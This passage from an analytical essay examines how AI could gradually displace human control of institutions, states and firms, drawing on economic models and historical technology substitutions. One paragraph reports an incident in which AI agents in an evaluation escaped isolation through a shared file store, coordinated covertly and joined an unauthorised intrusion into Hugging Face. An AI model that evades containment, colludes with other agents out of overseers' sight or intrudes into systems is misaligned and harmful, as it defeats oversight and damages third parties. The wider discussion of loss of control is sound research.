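The more serious difficulty is that the model treats α as fixed and known. Suppose a department makes a hundred important decisions a year and α falls from 0.9 to 0.8, perhaps because the supplier has updated the AI. A minister who is informed about 60 of these decisions would on average disagree with the AI's choice 12 times a year instead of 6, and would probably notice. A minister informed about 5 would disagree once a year instead of once every two years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model also treats the two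 parties' information as separate. If the minister's briefings come from the same AI as the proposals, the minister can feel well informed and still have no independent way of judging the proposals.

Emergencies could make matters worse. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments keep moving their analysts to the most visible crisis, until nobody is left to do long-term planning and AI does it instead. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. Those figures are weak evidence about timing because they come from equations Sahoo chose, not from data about governments. The mechanism is still plausible, because neglect of long-term planning takes longer to notice than neglect of other work.

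### Whether ordinary use is enough

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI wears institutions down even when people use it exactly as its designers intended. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law, journalism or higher education, rather than a particular court, newspaper or university. In their view, AI erodes expertise as people hand over skilled work, cuts decision-making short, and isolates people who would otherwise learn from one another and come to share a purpose.

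Their point about decisions is the most directly relevant to control. In a hierarchy, a draft passes through several people, each of whom can object. An AI system that goes straight from the file to the decision removes those chances to object. It may also remove chances for the institution to discover that one of its rules no longer works, which makes drift harder to spot.

In the abstract of his response, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school, argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work rather than as they do. Many people who face eviction, for instance, have no lawyer. For them the alternative to imperfect advice from AI is often no advice, and a tenant who uses AI to challenge an eviction has gained some ability to contest decisions. But the court hearing the case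 might also use AI to write its judgments with less thought, so ordinary use of AI could both increase and reduce people's control in the same court.

Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point. He thinks Hartzog and Silbey are right to focus on the roles and norms that hold an institution together rather than on its output. But he argues that those roles and norms were weakening before AI. In 2020, for example, *New York Times* reporters revolted against the editor of the opinion pages, a separate department, and the publisher gave in. Horwitz compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire. If he is right, ordinary use of AI would be enough to destroy a weak institution but perhaps not a sound one.

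Hartzog and Silbey themselves give an example of an institution that adapted. The March of Dimes, an American charity, began as a campaign against polio. When a technology, vaccination, made that work unnecessary, the charity's leaders noticed and chose to work on birth defects and premature birth instead.

Aghion and Tirole's model supports Hartzog and Silbey's weaker claim, that ordinary use can move real authority to AI. In the model, busy people reasonably stop checking advice that is nearly always good. Hartzog and Silbey's stronger claim, that such use will destroy institutions, rests on sociological theory and on the design of AI systems. A fair test would compare similar courts or newspapers that adopted AI to different degrees, and measure both how many people AI helped to use them and how much harm it did inside them.

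### What a state needs its citizens for

Governments could limit how much decision-making institutions hand to AI, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would also give governments less reason to act on their citizens' behalf. In the past, governments had reason to build schools because their economies needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights because their armies drew on the whole population.

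Some states already depend less on their people. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue a "rentier state". Its government taxes people little, and they take less part in politics. It can also use the oil money to keep the loyalty of the army and powerful families. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if AI produces most of a country's output and taxes on AI profits fund its government. The government would have less to gain from educated and productive citizens and more to gain from keeping the AI companies profitable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state's power relative to others, which has historically rested on wealth and population, may come to depend on how many advanced AI chips it has.

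States depend on people for more than taxes. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the population it recruits them from risks a mutiny. Judges and officials use their own judgment when they apply the law. Automated surveillance, weapons and administration would weaken these checks even if citizens still paid all the taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income could further weaken people's influence over government. People have some influence over a government that depends on their taxes. If they depended on its payments instead, the government would gain power over them while its other reasons to listen to them were weakening.

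Norway is an important counterexample because it has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It had a strong parliament, independent courts and free elections before it found oil, just as today's democracies would have them before AI revenue arrived. The history of oil states suggests that easy revenue helps rulers resist demands for new rights. That history is weaker evidence that such revenue leads established democracies to take away existing rights, which would require open steps against people who can still vote. But Norway also taxes its workers and needs people to staff its hospitals, ministries and army, so it is a counterexample only to the part of the argument about revenue.

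Votes could come to matter less even if everyone kept the right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI what laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Elections would still choose ministers, but those ministers would be like the one in Aghion and Tirole's model who decides 5% of the time. This seems more likely in a country like Norway than the open removal of rights, and it does not depend on where the state gets its money.

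### A veto that costs too much to use

People could lose control even if no AI system sought power and the people in charge of every organisation could switch its systems off. This could happen if switching them off were too expensive.

A haulage company's board might suspect that its AI is driving small suppliers into bankruptcy and switch it off for two weeks to investigate. If human planners then deliver late and customers move to a rival whose board has never interfered, the board will hesitate to intervene again. If competition is fierce enough, companies that ever use their veto lose out to those that never do, and the surviving boards have a veto they never use. Giving the AI stricter instructions could also put the company at a disadvantage if bankrupting suppliers was profitable. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those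 that give AI more control.

All the boards might prefer a world in which every company pauses when something looks wrong, but each does better still if its company carries on while the others pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had cooperated. People's loss of control would not be permanent as long as they could still agree to use their vetoes together.

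Some vetoes help a company compete. A board that stops its AI from signing a ruinous contract saves the company money, and a company whose board never checks may go bankrupt. But such vetoes are profitable overall only if the board is right more often than the AI, which becomes less likely as AI improves. Vetoes that protect people outside the company, such as its suppliers or the neighbours of a depot, cost it money even when the board is right, so competition discourages these vetoes most.

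Stock exchanges have partly solved this problem. After a very steep price fall, American exchanges suspend trading for everyone at once, so no trader loses business by stopping. A law that made all haulage companies in one country pause together would work the same way, although foreign competitors could carry on. Courts and tax offices have no competitors. If they stop using their vetoes, it will be for other reasons, such as the backlog that a pause would cause.

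### Whether people would let it happen

In August 2026, Jedlička objected that accounts of this kind assume "uninterrupted" progress in AI while institutions erode and the public looks on. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. Workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

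Jedlička also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and workers' rights, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. To be global, disempowerment would have to come about in very different ways under these systems.

Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people who lose influence in one domain find it harder to defend their influence in others. This explains why resistance might fail, but not why people would hardly try to resist.

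Mahoney and Thelen's distinction between displacement and drift suggests a better reply. People organise against changes they can see, such as a new machine, a bill in parliament or a round of redundancies. They can fight a vote on displacement, but drift gives them no similar occasion to organise, since people don't protest when a minister reads fewer briefings than last year. The screenwriters' strike is a partial counterexample, because the writers objected to the gradual use of AI inside existing studios and won contractual limits on it. However, they had a strong union and their own jobs at stake. Resistance seems most likely where modification threatens people's jobs, and least likely where it only shifts decisions to AI.

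People could lose control this way even if AI progress were interrupted. If protests or a war stopped the development of new models for five years, offices could spend those years adopting the models that already existed. An interruption would restore control only if institutions also took work back from AI. Differences between countries are a more serious obstacle to a worldwide loss of control, because a country that held back from giving work to AI would keep people who knew how to run its institutions. But it would face military and economic pressure from countries that had not held back.

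Resisting changes to an institution can even lead to its replacement. Typesetters in New York went on strike to fight the computers that were taking over their work. According to Horwitz, the strike helped close four newspapers, including the *New York Herald Tribune*, and did not keep the technology out. An insurer whose staff blocked automation might similarly lose its customers to an AI-only firm.

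Jedlička's critique is strongest against the idea that the whole world would lose control smoothly. It is less reassuring about any one ministry or company. Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenarios could hold for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them, and that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. In India, the rebellion of 1857 came 92 years after the emperor had signed away Bengal's revenue to the East India Company. The rebels rallied to his successor, who still had the title but no army or treasury. After defeating them, the British abolished the title, ended the Company's rule and governed India directly until 1947.

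## An economic model of when each kind of displacement occurs

A company might shed its staff a few at a time, or lose all its business to an AI-only rival. Which happens may depend on whether people and AI produce more together or apart. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), of Google DeepMind, build this idea into an economic model in *Organizing Intelligence*. In the model, people can gradually leave firms that mix people and AI, or all human-only firms can disappear at once. The paper presents these results as consequences of its assumptions, not as forecasts.

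### Competence, coordination and the size of firms

Every worker in the model, human or AI, has some task skills and some ability to coordinate. In the paper's main example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Firms need both skills. If a firm's members average a at coding and b at writing, its competence is

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

This is the harmonic mean, which drops sharply if either skill is weak. A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. An AI system that scored 4 at both would be more competent than any of these people alone, but less competent than a team of them.

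Coordination determines how well output holds up as a firm grows. A larger firm can divide its work more finely, but its members spend more time passing on information and sorting out misunderstandings. In a firm of m agents whose average coordination is c, each agent produces on average

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the loss from imperfect coordination, which keeps growing as long as c is below 1. Output per agent therefore peaks when the firm has

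m* = 1.75/(1−c) − 1

members. Coders and writers both coordinate at 0.75, so their best firm has six people. Better task skills raise output at every size and leave the best size where it was. Better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile: the best size is 34 agents at a coordination of 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, output per agent keeps rising with size, and a single giant AI-only firm would supply almost the whole of a very large market. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, limited capacity and competition among AI providers to prevent this in practice.

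The number of people is fixed, but firms can rent as many copies of the AI system as they want for r each. People refuse to work for less than their reservation wage, w, which reflects what else they could do with their time. Competition is strong enough that every firm just breaks even.

### When people leave gradually and when they leave at once

Suppose a share λ of a firm's agents are human and the rest are AI. Imas and colleagues write ā(λ) for the highest output per agent the firm can reach at its best size. The curve runs from ā(0), for an AI-only firm, to ā(1), for a human-only firm, and its shape in between determines how people lose their jobs.

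If the curve is concave, it lies above the straight line between its ends, so a mixed firm produces more than separate human and AI firms would with the same agents. This happens when people and AI have complementary skills. For example, if people score 2 and 1 on two tasks, AI scores 1 and 2, and both coordinate equally well, either group alone has a competence of 1.33, but an even mix has 1.5.

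A convex curve lies below the line, so people and AI produce more in separate firms. In one of the paper's examples, people and AI have the same task skills, but people coordinate at 0.8 and AI at 0.4. Human-only firms produce 1.61 per agent and AI-only firms 1.10, an average of 1.36. A firm with an even mix produces only 1.26 per agent, because the AI agents prevent it from growing to the size at which human coordination helps most.

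Proposition 5 of the paper describes what happens as AI improves continuously, in an economy with one type of human worker. For the gradual case, it assumes that the curve stays strictly concave. Each mix of people and AI must also have a single best size, below some common limit, that the available workers and the market can support. Output, employment, firm size and the human share then all change without jumps. Nobody has a job exactly when

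1 + ā′(0)/ā(0) ≤ w/r

where ā′(0) is the slope of the curve at its AI-only end. The left side is the value of the first person added to an AI-only firm, measured in AI copies. People disappear from firms when even that first person is worth no more than the wage he or she would accept.

For the sudden case, the proposition assumes that the curve stays strictly convex, that the best human-only and AI-only firms fit the available workers and the market, and that some AI-only firms already operate. Everyone has a job as long as ā(0)/r is below ā(1)/w, and nobody does once

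ā(0)/r > ā(1)/w

Each side is the output per unit of money when people are paid w, the least they will accept. Before the crossing, competition sets pay at r × ā(1)/ā(0), so people earn less as AI gets better. Once pay falls to w, people accept no further cut, and all human-only firms become unprofitable at the same moment.

The gradual case can also end with no people employed while they are still better than AI at one of the tasks. In another of the paper's examples, people score 1 on the first task and 2 on the second. AI scores 1.5 on the first, and its score on the second rises from 1. People and AI cost the same and coordinate equally well. People make up about 66% of the workforce at the start and 43% when AI's second score reaches 1.25. By the time it reaches 1.5, the firm employs no people, although they still score 2 on that task. At that point, adding a person would lower the firm's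 average on the first task by as much as it would raise the average on the second.

The curve can change shape. In one example from Imas and colleagues, improving only AI's coordination turns the curve from concave to convex. Unemployment could then rise slowly for a while before jumping.

### The two paths in numbers

Imas and colleagues trace both kinds of displacement in an economy of six coders, six writers and two human coordinators, with w and r both equal to 1. This example goes slightly beyond the proposition, which allows only one type of worker, but the coordinators are out of work throughout, and the coders and writers work in equal numbers.

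On the path within firms, AI coordinates at 0.96 and its skill at both tasks rises from 3. At the start, a mixed firm has 11 agents, of which 4.58 are human specialists (the model allows fractions of people). When AI's skill reaches 3.15, the firm employs 2.39 specialists, and at about 3.3 it employs none, though it still has roughly 11 agents. A balanced human team has a competence of 5, so the specialists still add skill when they leave. But they coordinate at only 0.75, and a firm of this size loses more from their poorer coordination than it gains from their skill.

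This path begins after human-only firms have lost the market, so replacement comes first and a mixed firm then sheds the remaining people. The market is also small enough to limit the firm to about a quarter of the 43 agents that an AI-only firm would otherwise choose. In a larger firm, the specialists' coordination would have been an even greater handicap.

On the path between firms, AI's skill stays at 4 and its coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.852, and then none do. At the best firm size, output per agent is

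L × e^(0.75+c) × ((1−c)/1.75)^(1−c)

which gives 13.8 for a human team, with L = 5 and c = 0.75. AI-only firms overtake it as follows.

| AI coordination | Best size of an AI-only firm | Output per AI agent | Output per person in a human-only firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.75 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| 0.85 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| 0.86 | 11.5 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

Since a person and an AI copy cost the same, the firm with the higher output per agent produces more cheaply. Between 0.85 and 0.86, AI's output rises by only 2.5%, but that is enough to move AI-only firms from slightly more expensive to slightly cheaper. Imas and colleagues conclude that a coordination improvement too small to show up on any benchmark could reorganise an economy that is close to its tipping point. Pay falls beforehand, from 1.14 to 1, but employment does not.

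At a coordination of 0.80 the curve is still concave, so the specialists work alongside AI. They move into human-only firms only as the crossing approaches. At the crossing, the same formula gives an output of 13.77 per agent for a half-human firm, compared with 13.78 for a human-only or AI-only one. Keeping half the workforce human would reduce output by less than a tenth of one per cent, but firms that only just break even would then make a loss.

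### How far the sudden drop depends on the assumptions

The results depend heavily on the reservation wage. Imas and colleagues first analyse this economy with a reservation wage of 0.25, and all twelve specialists keep their jobs in each of four snapshots of different AI capabilities, including one in which AI outperforms every person at both tasks and at coordination. The reservation wage of 1 applies only to this economy's two displacement paths. If it had stayed at 0.25 on the path between firms, the specialists could have met the competition by accepting a wage of about 0.98 when AI coordination reached 0.86, and about 0.60 as it approached 1. Employment drops suddenly because people can afford to refuse low pay. A minimum wage or generous unemployment benefits could have the same effect as a high reservation wage.

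The price of AI matters too. If r fell by an eighth while AI coordination was still 0.80, all twelve specialists would lose their jobs without any improvement in AI. So tests of what AI can do, even good tests of coordination, would not be enough to locate the tipping point.

"Sudden" here also means sudden relative to AI capability, not time. Imas and colleagues compare where the economy settles at one level of AI with where it settles at the next, and leave out how long the change takes. In life insurance, licences, contracts and customers' habits could spread a jump over decades. If AI improved quickly, people could go through the whole gradual path in a year or two.

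The model also doesn't track particular companies. If the human share of firms falls from 60% to 50%, existing firms may have cut staff, or entrants with fewer staff may have driven them out. A human-only company could also dismiss everyone in one day and carry on under the same name. Concave and convex curves therefore do not correspond exactly to modification and replacement. They are related because a company can change step by step only if it can survive every step. With a concave curve, half-automated firms are profitable, so an incumbent can pass through that stage. With a convex curve, they lose money, so an incumbent has to automate completely in one move or be replaced by an entrant.

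Change inside a surviving institution can also be abrupt. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models an organisation that gives each task to humans or AI, whichever costs less after allowing for the risk of errors, legal trouble and reputational damage. If nothing requires a minimum human share, the whole task passes to AI as soon as AI becomes cheaper. An insurer might hand over all its claims in one month and all its underwriting three years later. Its total staff would then fall fairly smoothly, but only because AI becomes cheaper at different times for different tasks.

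### How well AI agents work together now

Coordination is decisive in the model, but measurements of how well AI agents coordinate are still rough. Suppose total output is proportional to the number of agents raised to some power. If the exponent is 1, doubling the agents doubles the output. In the example's formula, this exponent equals c once a firm is large. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord of 0.48 to 0.68 for today's AI agents, which means ten times as many agents would produce about three to five times as much.

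Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 475*, quotes Ord's example of a swarm of four agents that needed about twice as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as a single agent to perform equally well. Each agent in the swarm processed only half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time by working in parallel. Ord's exponents therefore compare a swarm with one agent that works for longer. They don't measure a firm's output, so they aren't comparable to the 0.852 in the earlier example, which follows from invented skill scores.

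The exponents may also understate the value of swarms. Imas and colleagues point out that the exponents don't account for speed, which customers will pay for. Ord adds in a forum comment that the measurements don't extend to the longest texts that current models can handle. Beyond that length, a single agent has to compress its own notes, and adding agents may become a competitive alternative.

Some arrangements are much worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied language models that debate their answers to difficult test questions. They estimated exponents of 0.01 and 0.13 on two sets of questions, compared with 0.55 for people pulling a rope in experiments that Ringelmann published in 1913. With these exponents, eight people pull about three times as hard as one, while eight debating models are equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.31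 models working alone. But copies of a model that all answer the same question have little work to divide, so debate is close to the least favourable case for AI.

Better organisation can improve coordination without a better model. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how the coding company Cursor redesigned its swarm of AI agents and had it retry rebuilding the database program SQLite from its documentation, a task the old swarm had struggled with. According to *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a commentary on Lin's post, clashes between agents' edits fell from over 70,000 to under 1,000 with the same underlying model. This is one company's account of one project, and in software it is unusually easy to check whether the parts fit together. Still, the result suggests that AI coordination could improve faster than new models appear.

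Imas and colleagues also count an incident from July 2026 as a failure of coordination. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared store of files, turned it into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did fail to carry out their assigned tasks properly, but they also organised themselves on a large scale for a purpose nobody had given them. The model represents coordination by its effect on a firm's output, so it cannot show whether AIs are working together for their owners or against them.

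### Signs of displacement so far

Online freelance platforms may be the closest real-world match to the sudden case. Imas and colleagues cite two studies which found that after AI tools arrived, there were fewer jobs and freelancers earned less, while the remaining jobs became more complex. In the model, a freelancer is a one-person, human-only firm with no colleagues to make up for weak skills, so AI should undercut such firms first.

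This evidence fits the model but does not show a cliff, because earnings fell but did not disappear. The freelancers may not even have lost work to AI-only firms. A client who used to hire a freelance copywriter may now have an employee do the work with a chatbot, in which case the freelancer has lost the job to a mixed firm.

Displacement inside companies looks more gradual. Imas and colleagues report studies in which junior employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by between 7.7% and 19%, through reduced hiring, while senior employment held steady or grew. They attribute the difference to senior workers' advantage in coordination, and also cite the smaller, flatter structure of AI-native startups. Other differences might also explain the result, such as senior workers' legal protection against dismissal and their knowledge of their employer's customers. A direct test of the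 convex case would need a market where AI-only and human-only firms already compete, and data on how each kind of firm's costs change as AI improves.

### What models based on tasks can and cannot show

Most economic models of automation divide production into tasks and assign each one to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Imas and colleagues place Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) in this tradition, along with earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo. As AI takes over more tasks in such a model, wages typically rise at first, because automation makes the remaining human work more productive, and then fall as AI takes over that work too.

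Imas and colleagues prove that if doubling a firm always doubles its output, their model gives the same total output and division of tasks as a task-based model, and the same wages once firms use machines. But under that assumption, it makes no difference how the economy is divided into firms, because one large company and a thousand small ones produce the same amount at the same cost. A purely task-based model can therefore predict how much work passes to AI, but not whether this happens inside old organisations or new ones.

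Adding coordination to a task-based model also changes when people lose their jobs. Under the conditions of the gradual case, with one type of human worker, nobody has a job once

h + (c_human − c_AI) × ln(1 + m*) ≤ w/r

Here h is people's output relative to AI's on the task where they compare best, and m* is the best size of an AI-only firm. In the paper's example, AI is twice as productive as people on every task, so h is 0.5, while people coordinate at 0.95 and w/r is 0.6. People keep some jobs, despite being worse at every task, until AI's coordination reaches about 0.88. AI is then better value for money, even though people still coordinate better. At that point, the best AI-only firm has about three agents, and people's remaining advantage in coordination is worth 0.07 × 1.43, or 0.10.

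### Why firms might automate more than their owners would like

Neither a task-based model nor the model of Imas and colleagues, as described so far, gives firms a reason to regret automating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, supply one: workers are also customers. In their model, N identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves s in wages, but each further task is harder to automate, at a rate k. A worker who loses a job spends less, which reduces demand for the products of all the firms together by d. Since the firms share the market equally, the one that dismissed the worker bears only d/N of that loss. Each firm's most profitable choice, whatever the others do, is therefore to automate a share

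(s − d/N)/k

of its tasks, although all of them would earn more if each automated only (s − d)/k. Both shares must lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the sector's products, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income. Then s is 0.7 of a wage and d is 0.35. If k is one wage, the outcome depends on the number of firms.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks each firm automates | Gain in profit from automation, as a share of the original wage bill |
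|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% |
| 7 | 65% | 1.6% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% |

A single firm bears the whole loss of demand that its automation causes, so it stops automating at the level that is best for its owners. When there are very many firms, each automates twice as much as a single firm would, and they earn no more than if none had automated. Every firm can foresee this, but a firm that holds back alone still loses sales as overall demand falls, and it doesn't save on wages.

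Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits would change the firms' choices, because neither alters what a firm gains from automating one more task. A tax on each automated task could change them if it equalled the loss that falls on other firms, which is 0.3 of a wage with seven firms. If laid-off workers move to better-paid jobs, firms instead automate too little, because each receives only part of the extra demand it creates.

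The size of the effect depends heavily on how much of their income workers spend on their own sector's products. Half is far too much for a single industry. If insurers' staff spent 2% of their income on insurance and there were very many insurers, each would still automate 70% of its tasks, but the best level for all of them together would be 68.6%. Half is more plausible for the economy as a whole, but spending by owners and governments also matters there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that spending by owners does not eliminate the excess automation, but they do not show that the excess stays large.

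In the basic version of the model, every firm is an incumbent that automates its own tasks, so the model describes incremental modification. Each owner can act sensibly and still end up worse off, which weakens the hope that owners would stop automating once it stopped being profitable.

### What employment leaves out

These models describe who has a job and which firms supply the market, but control also depends on ownership, law and force. In the model of Imas and colleagues, firms rent AI copies at a fixed price, and the results are the same whether millions of people own the computers or one company does. The model therefore cannot settle the dispute over whether owning capital would keep people in charge. An AI-only firm might faithfully carry out its human shareholders' decisions, while a firm whose staff is nine-tenths human might follow plans that AI wrote and nobody checked.

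A law that requires people to do some minimum share of a task can keep them in jobs without keeping them in control, because a company could comply by employing people to approve whatever the AI proposes. Banerjee and colleagues allow for such a rule, but they leave out how an organisation divides the right to decide between people and AI. The conditions in Proposition 5 also assume firms that sell something and can go out of business, so they do not apply to courts or ministries.

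Finally, the model of Imas and colleagues assumes that firms buy what they need rather than seize it, and that people without jobs still have something to fall back on, worth w. In practice, this fallback includes homes, savings and public benefits, which depend on a state that protects property and pays what it owes. If people lost these things, w would fall and more of them would accept whatever work AI-run firms offered. There could then be full employment because people had lost so much control that they could no longer afford to refuse work.

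## What past technology substitutions show

Past substitutions give some idea of how long displacement takes, which the economic models leave out. They also show when firms using an old technology managed to switch to the new one, and when they lost their business to firms that had started with it.

### A formula for substitution

New technologies often take over from old ones along an S-shaped curve. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, derived such a curve from a few assumptions and found that it fitted data on a wide variety of substitutions. If f is the new technology's share of the market, their law is

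f/(1 − f) = exp[2α(t − t0)]

where t is the date, t0 is the date at which the new technology has half the market, and α determines the speed. The left side is the ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's, and it grows by the same percentage every year.

Suppose AI-only insurers raise their share of home insurance from 1% to 5% in four years. The ratio of their share to their rivals' share rises from 1/99 to 1/19, or about 51% a year, which makes 2α about 0.41. At that rate, they reach half the market, where the ratio is 1, in another ln 19 / 0.41 years, or about seven. They reach 90% about twelve and a half years after they had 5%. Their rivals lose only four percentage points in the first four years, but nearly forty in the four years around the midpoint.

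Small errors in the early figures change the forecast a great deal. If the starting share was really 2%, reaching the same 5% four years later would put the halfway point more than twelve years after that, instead of seven.

The law also assumes that the new technology will win and that its advantage over the old one will stay much the same. It applies once the new technology has a foothold. It fails if the new technology stalls because the old one is still better at some jobs, or if an improvement suddenly opens up new uses. It would also fail in a market that tips all at once, as in the convex case of the model by Imas and colleagues. Robinson adds in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change* that simple models of competition mislead because technologies also complement one another and develop together. Market share also doesn't show whether the old firms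 adopted the new technology or closed.

### Horses and tractors

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 25 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. Over the same decades, lorries and cars replaced horses on the roads.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes a 1915 booklet in which tractor sellers told farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. A farming magazine published a prediction that tractors would take over the heaviest work and leave horses in better condition and spirits. This optimism had a precedent, because canals and railways had left horses with plenty to do. The forecast seemed right for a long time. In 1940, most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules.

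Many farms used both horses and tractors for years. Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, attribute this largely to the limits of early tractors, which could pull a plough but were mostly unsuitable for weeding between rows of growing maize or cotton. Gross likewise found that tractor adoption was limited until manufacturers made tractors suitable for more kinds of work. A farmer who needed horses for weeding had to feed them all year, so each job that tractors could not do kept horses available for other jobs too. Once tractors could do the last of the jobs that required horses, farmers had no reason to keep any.

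Even if people and AI worked well together for a long time, that would be weak evidence that people had a lasting place in production. Their place depends on whether the jobs that AI does badly are becoming fewer.

Most horses disappeared from farms that continued under the same owners, which resembles modification. But the tractor also changed which farms survived. Olmstead and Rhode found that larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors, and that adopting them made farms larger. Since farmland was limited, many farms could grow only by taking over other farms' land. The number of American farms fell from over six million in 1920 to about four million in 1960, although better-paid work in the cities also drew people away.

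### Factories that changed only the engine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling. Belts ran from these to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Workers in a large plant might have to oil and align thousands of feet of shafts and belts.

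Manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, but they mostly replaced the steam engine and kept the rest of the factory the same. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This saved money where electricity let a mill use cheap water power from a few miles away, but it did not improve how work inside the mill was organised.

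Some manufacturers later gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor, because the machines could then be placed wherever the work required. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts or walls strong enough to support them. Companies could build single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and alter one department without stopping the rest.

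Electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical drive in American factories in 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. David and Wright put the share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. The Fisher–Pry law fits these figures quite well, since a share of 5% in 1900 and 50% in 1919 implies about 82% in 1929. But manufacturing productivity (output relative to capital and labour) grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Someone who tracked only the share of electric motors would have had no warning of this jump.

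The economic historian Paul David explained in 1990 that the delay occurred because owners found it unprofitable to replace factories that still worked (quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). Suppose an old steam-powered factory costs $10 to run for each unit it makes. A new electric one costs $7 per unit to run, plus $4 per unit to recover the cost of building it. The owner keeps the old factory because $10 per unit is less than the $11 total for a new electric one. A company with no factory chooses the electric design, because a new steam-powered factory would also cost $4 per unit to build, for a total of $14. The established owner faces the same choice as that company only when the old factory wears out or growing demand requires another one.

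Other changes contributed to the surge of the 1920s. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper after about 1914. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped push industrial wages, relative to prices, 50 to 70% above their level a decade earlier, which gave employers more reason to save labour. The case is good evidence that fitting a new technology into an old layout can waste most of its potential, but weaker evidence about how long the waste would have lasted if wages and power prices had stayed the same.

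An established manufacturer with enough money could close its old plant, open an electric one and keep its name and customers. But some owners kept their old plants, and a number of these still used line shafts in the 1960s.

### Ninety years to automate the telephone exchange

Early telephone companies employed operators to connect each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and diverted his calls. He offered to sell it to the Bell System, the group of companies that AT&T later headed. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Bell did not reply. Its managers thought that operators gave more flexible and intelligent service, and they disliked asking customers to dial.

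AT&T opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32% of the Bell System by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, didn't close until June 1978. The company had a strong incentive to move faster, since operators made up more than half of its workforce in the 1920s. It also had plenty of capital and made its own equipment.

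*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes the early delay largely to how many other activities depended on the operators. An operator who connected a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket, helped callers who had a wrong number and passed on emergencies. Automatic switching required new telephones, directories, buildings and accounts, and a public that knew how to dial. It also required a new kind of telephone number, because callers in large cities were used to asking for an exchange by name and could not dial a name until AT&T printed letters beside the digits on the dial.

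Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to explain why a company in this position might not automate at all. Suppose two linked tasks together cost $1 before any savings. Automating each task saves 15 cents, and using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, saves 20 cents because the tasks then fit together.

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Both tasks manual | 80 cents |
| One manual, one automatic | 85 cents |
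| Both automatic | 50 cents |

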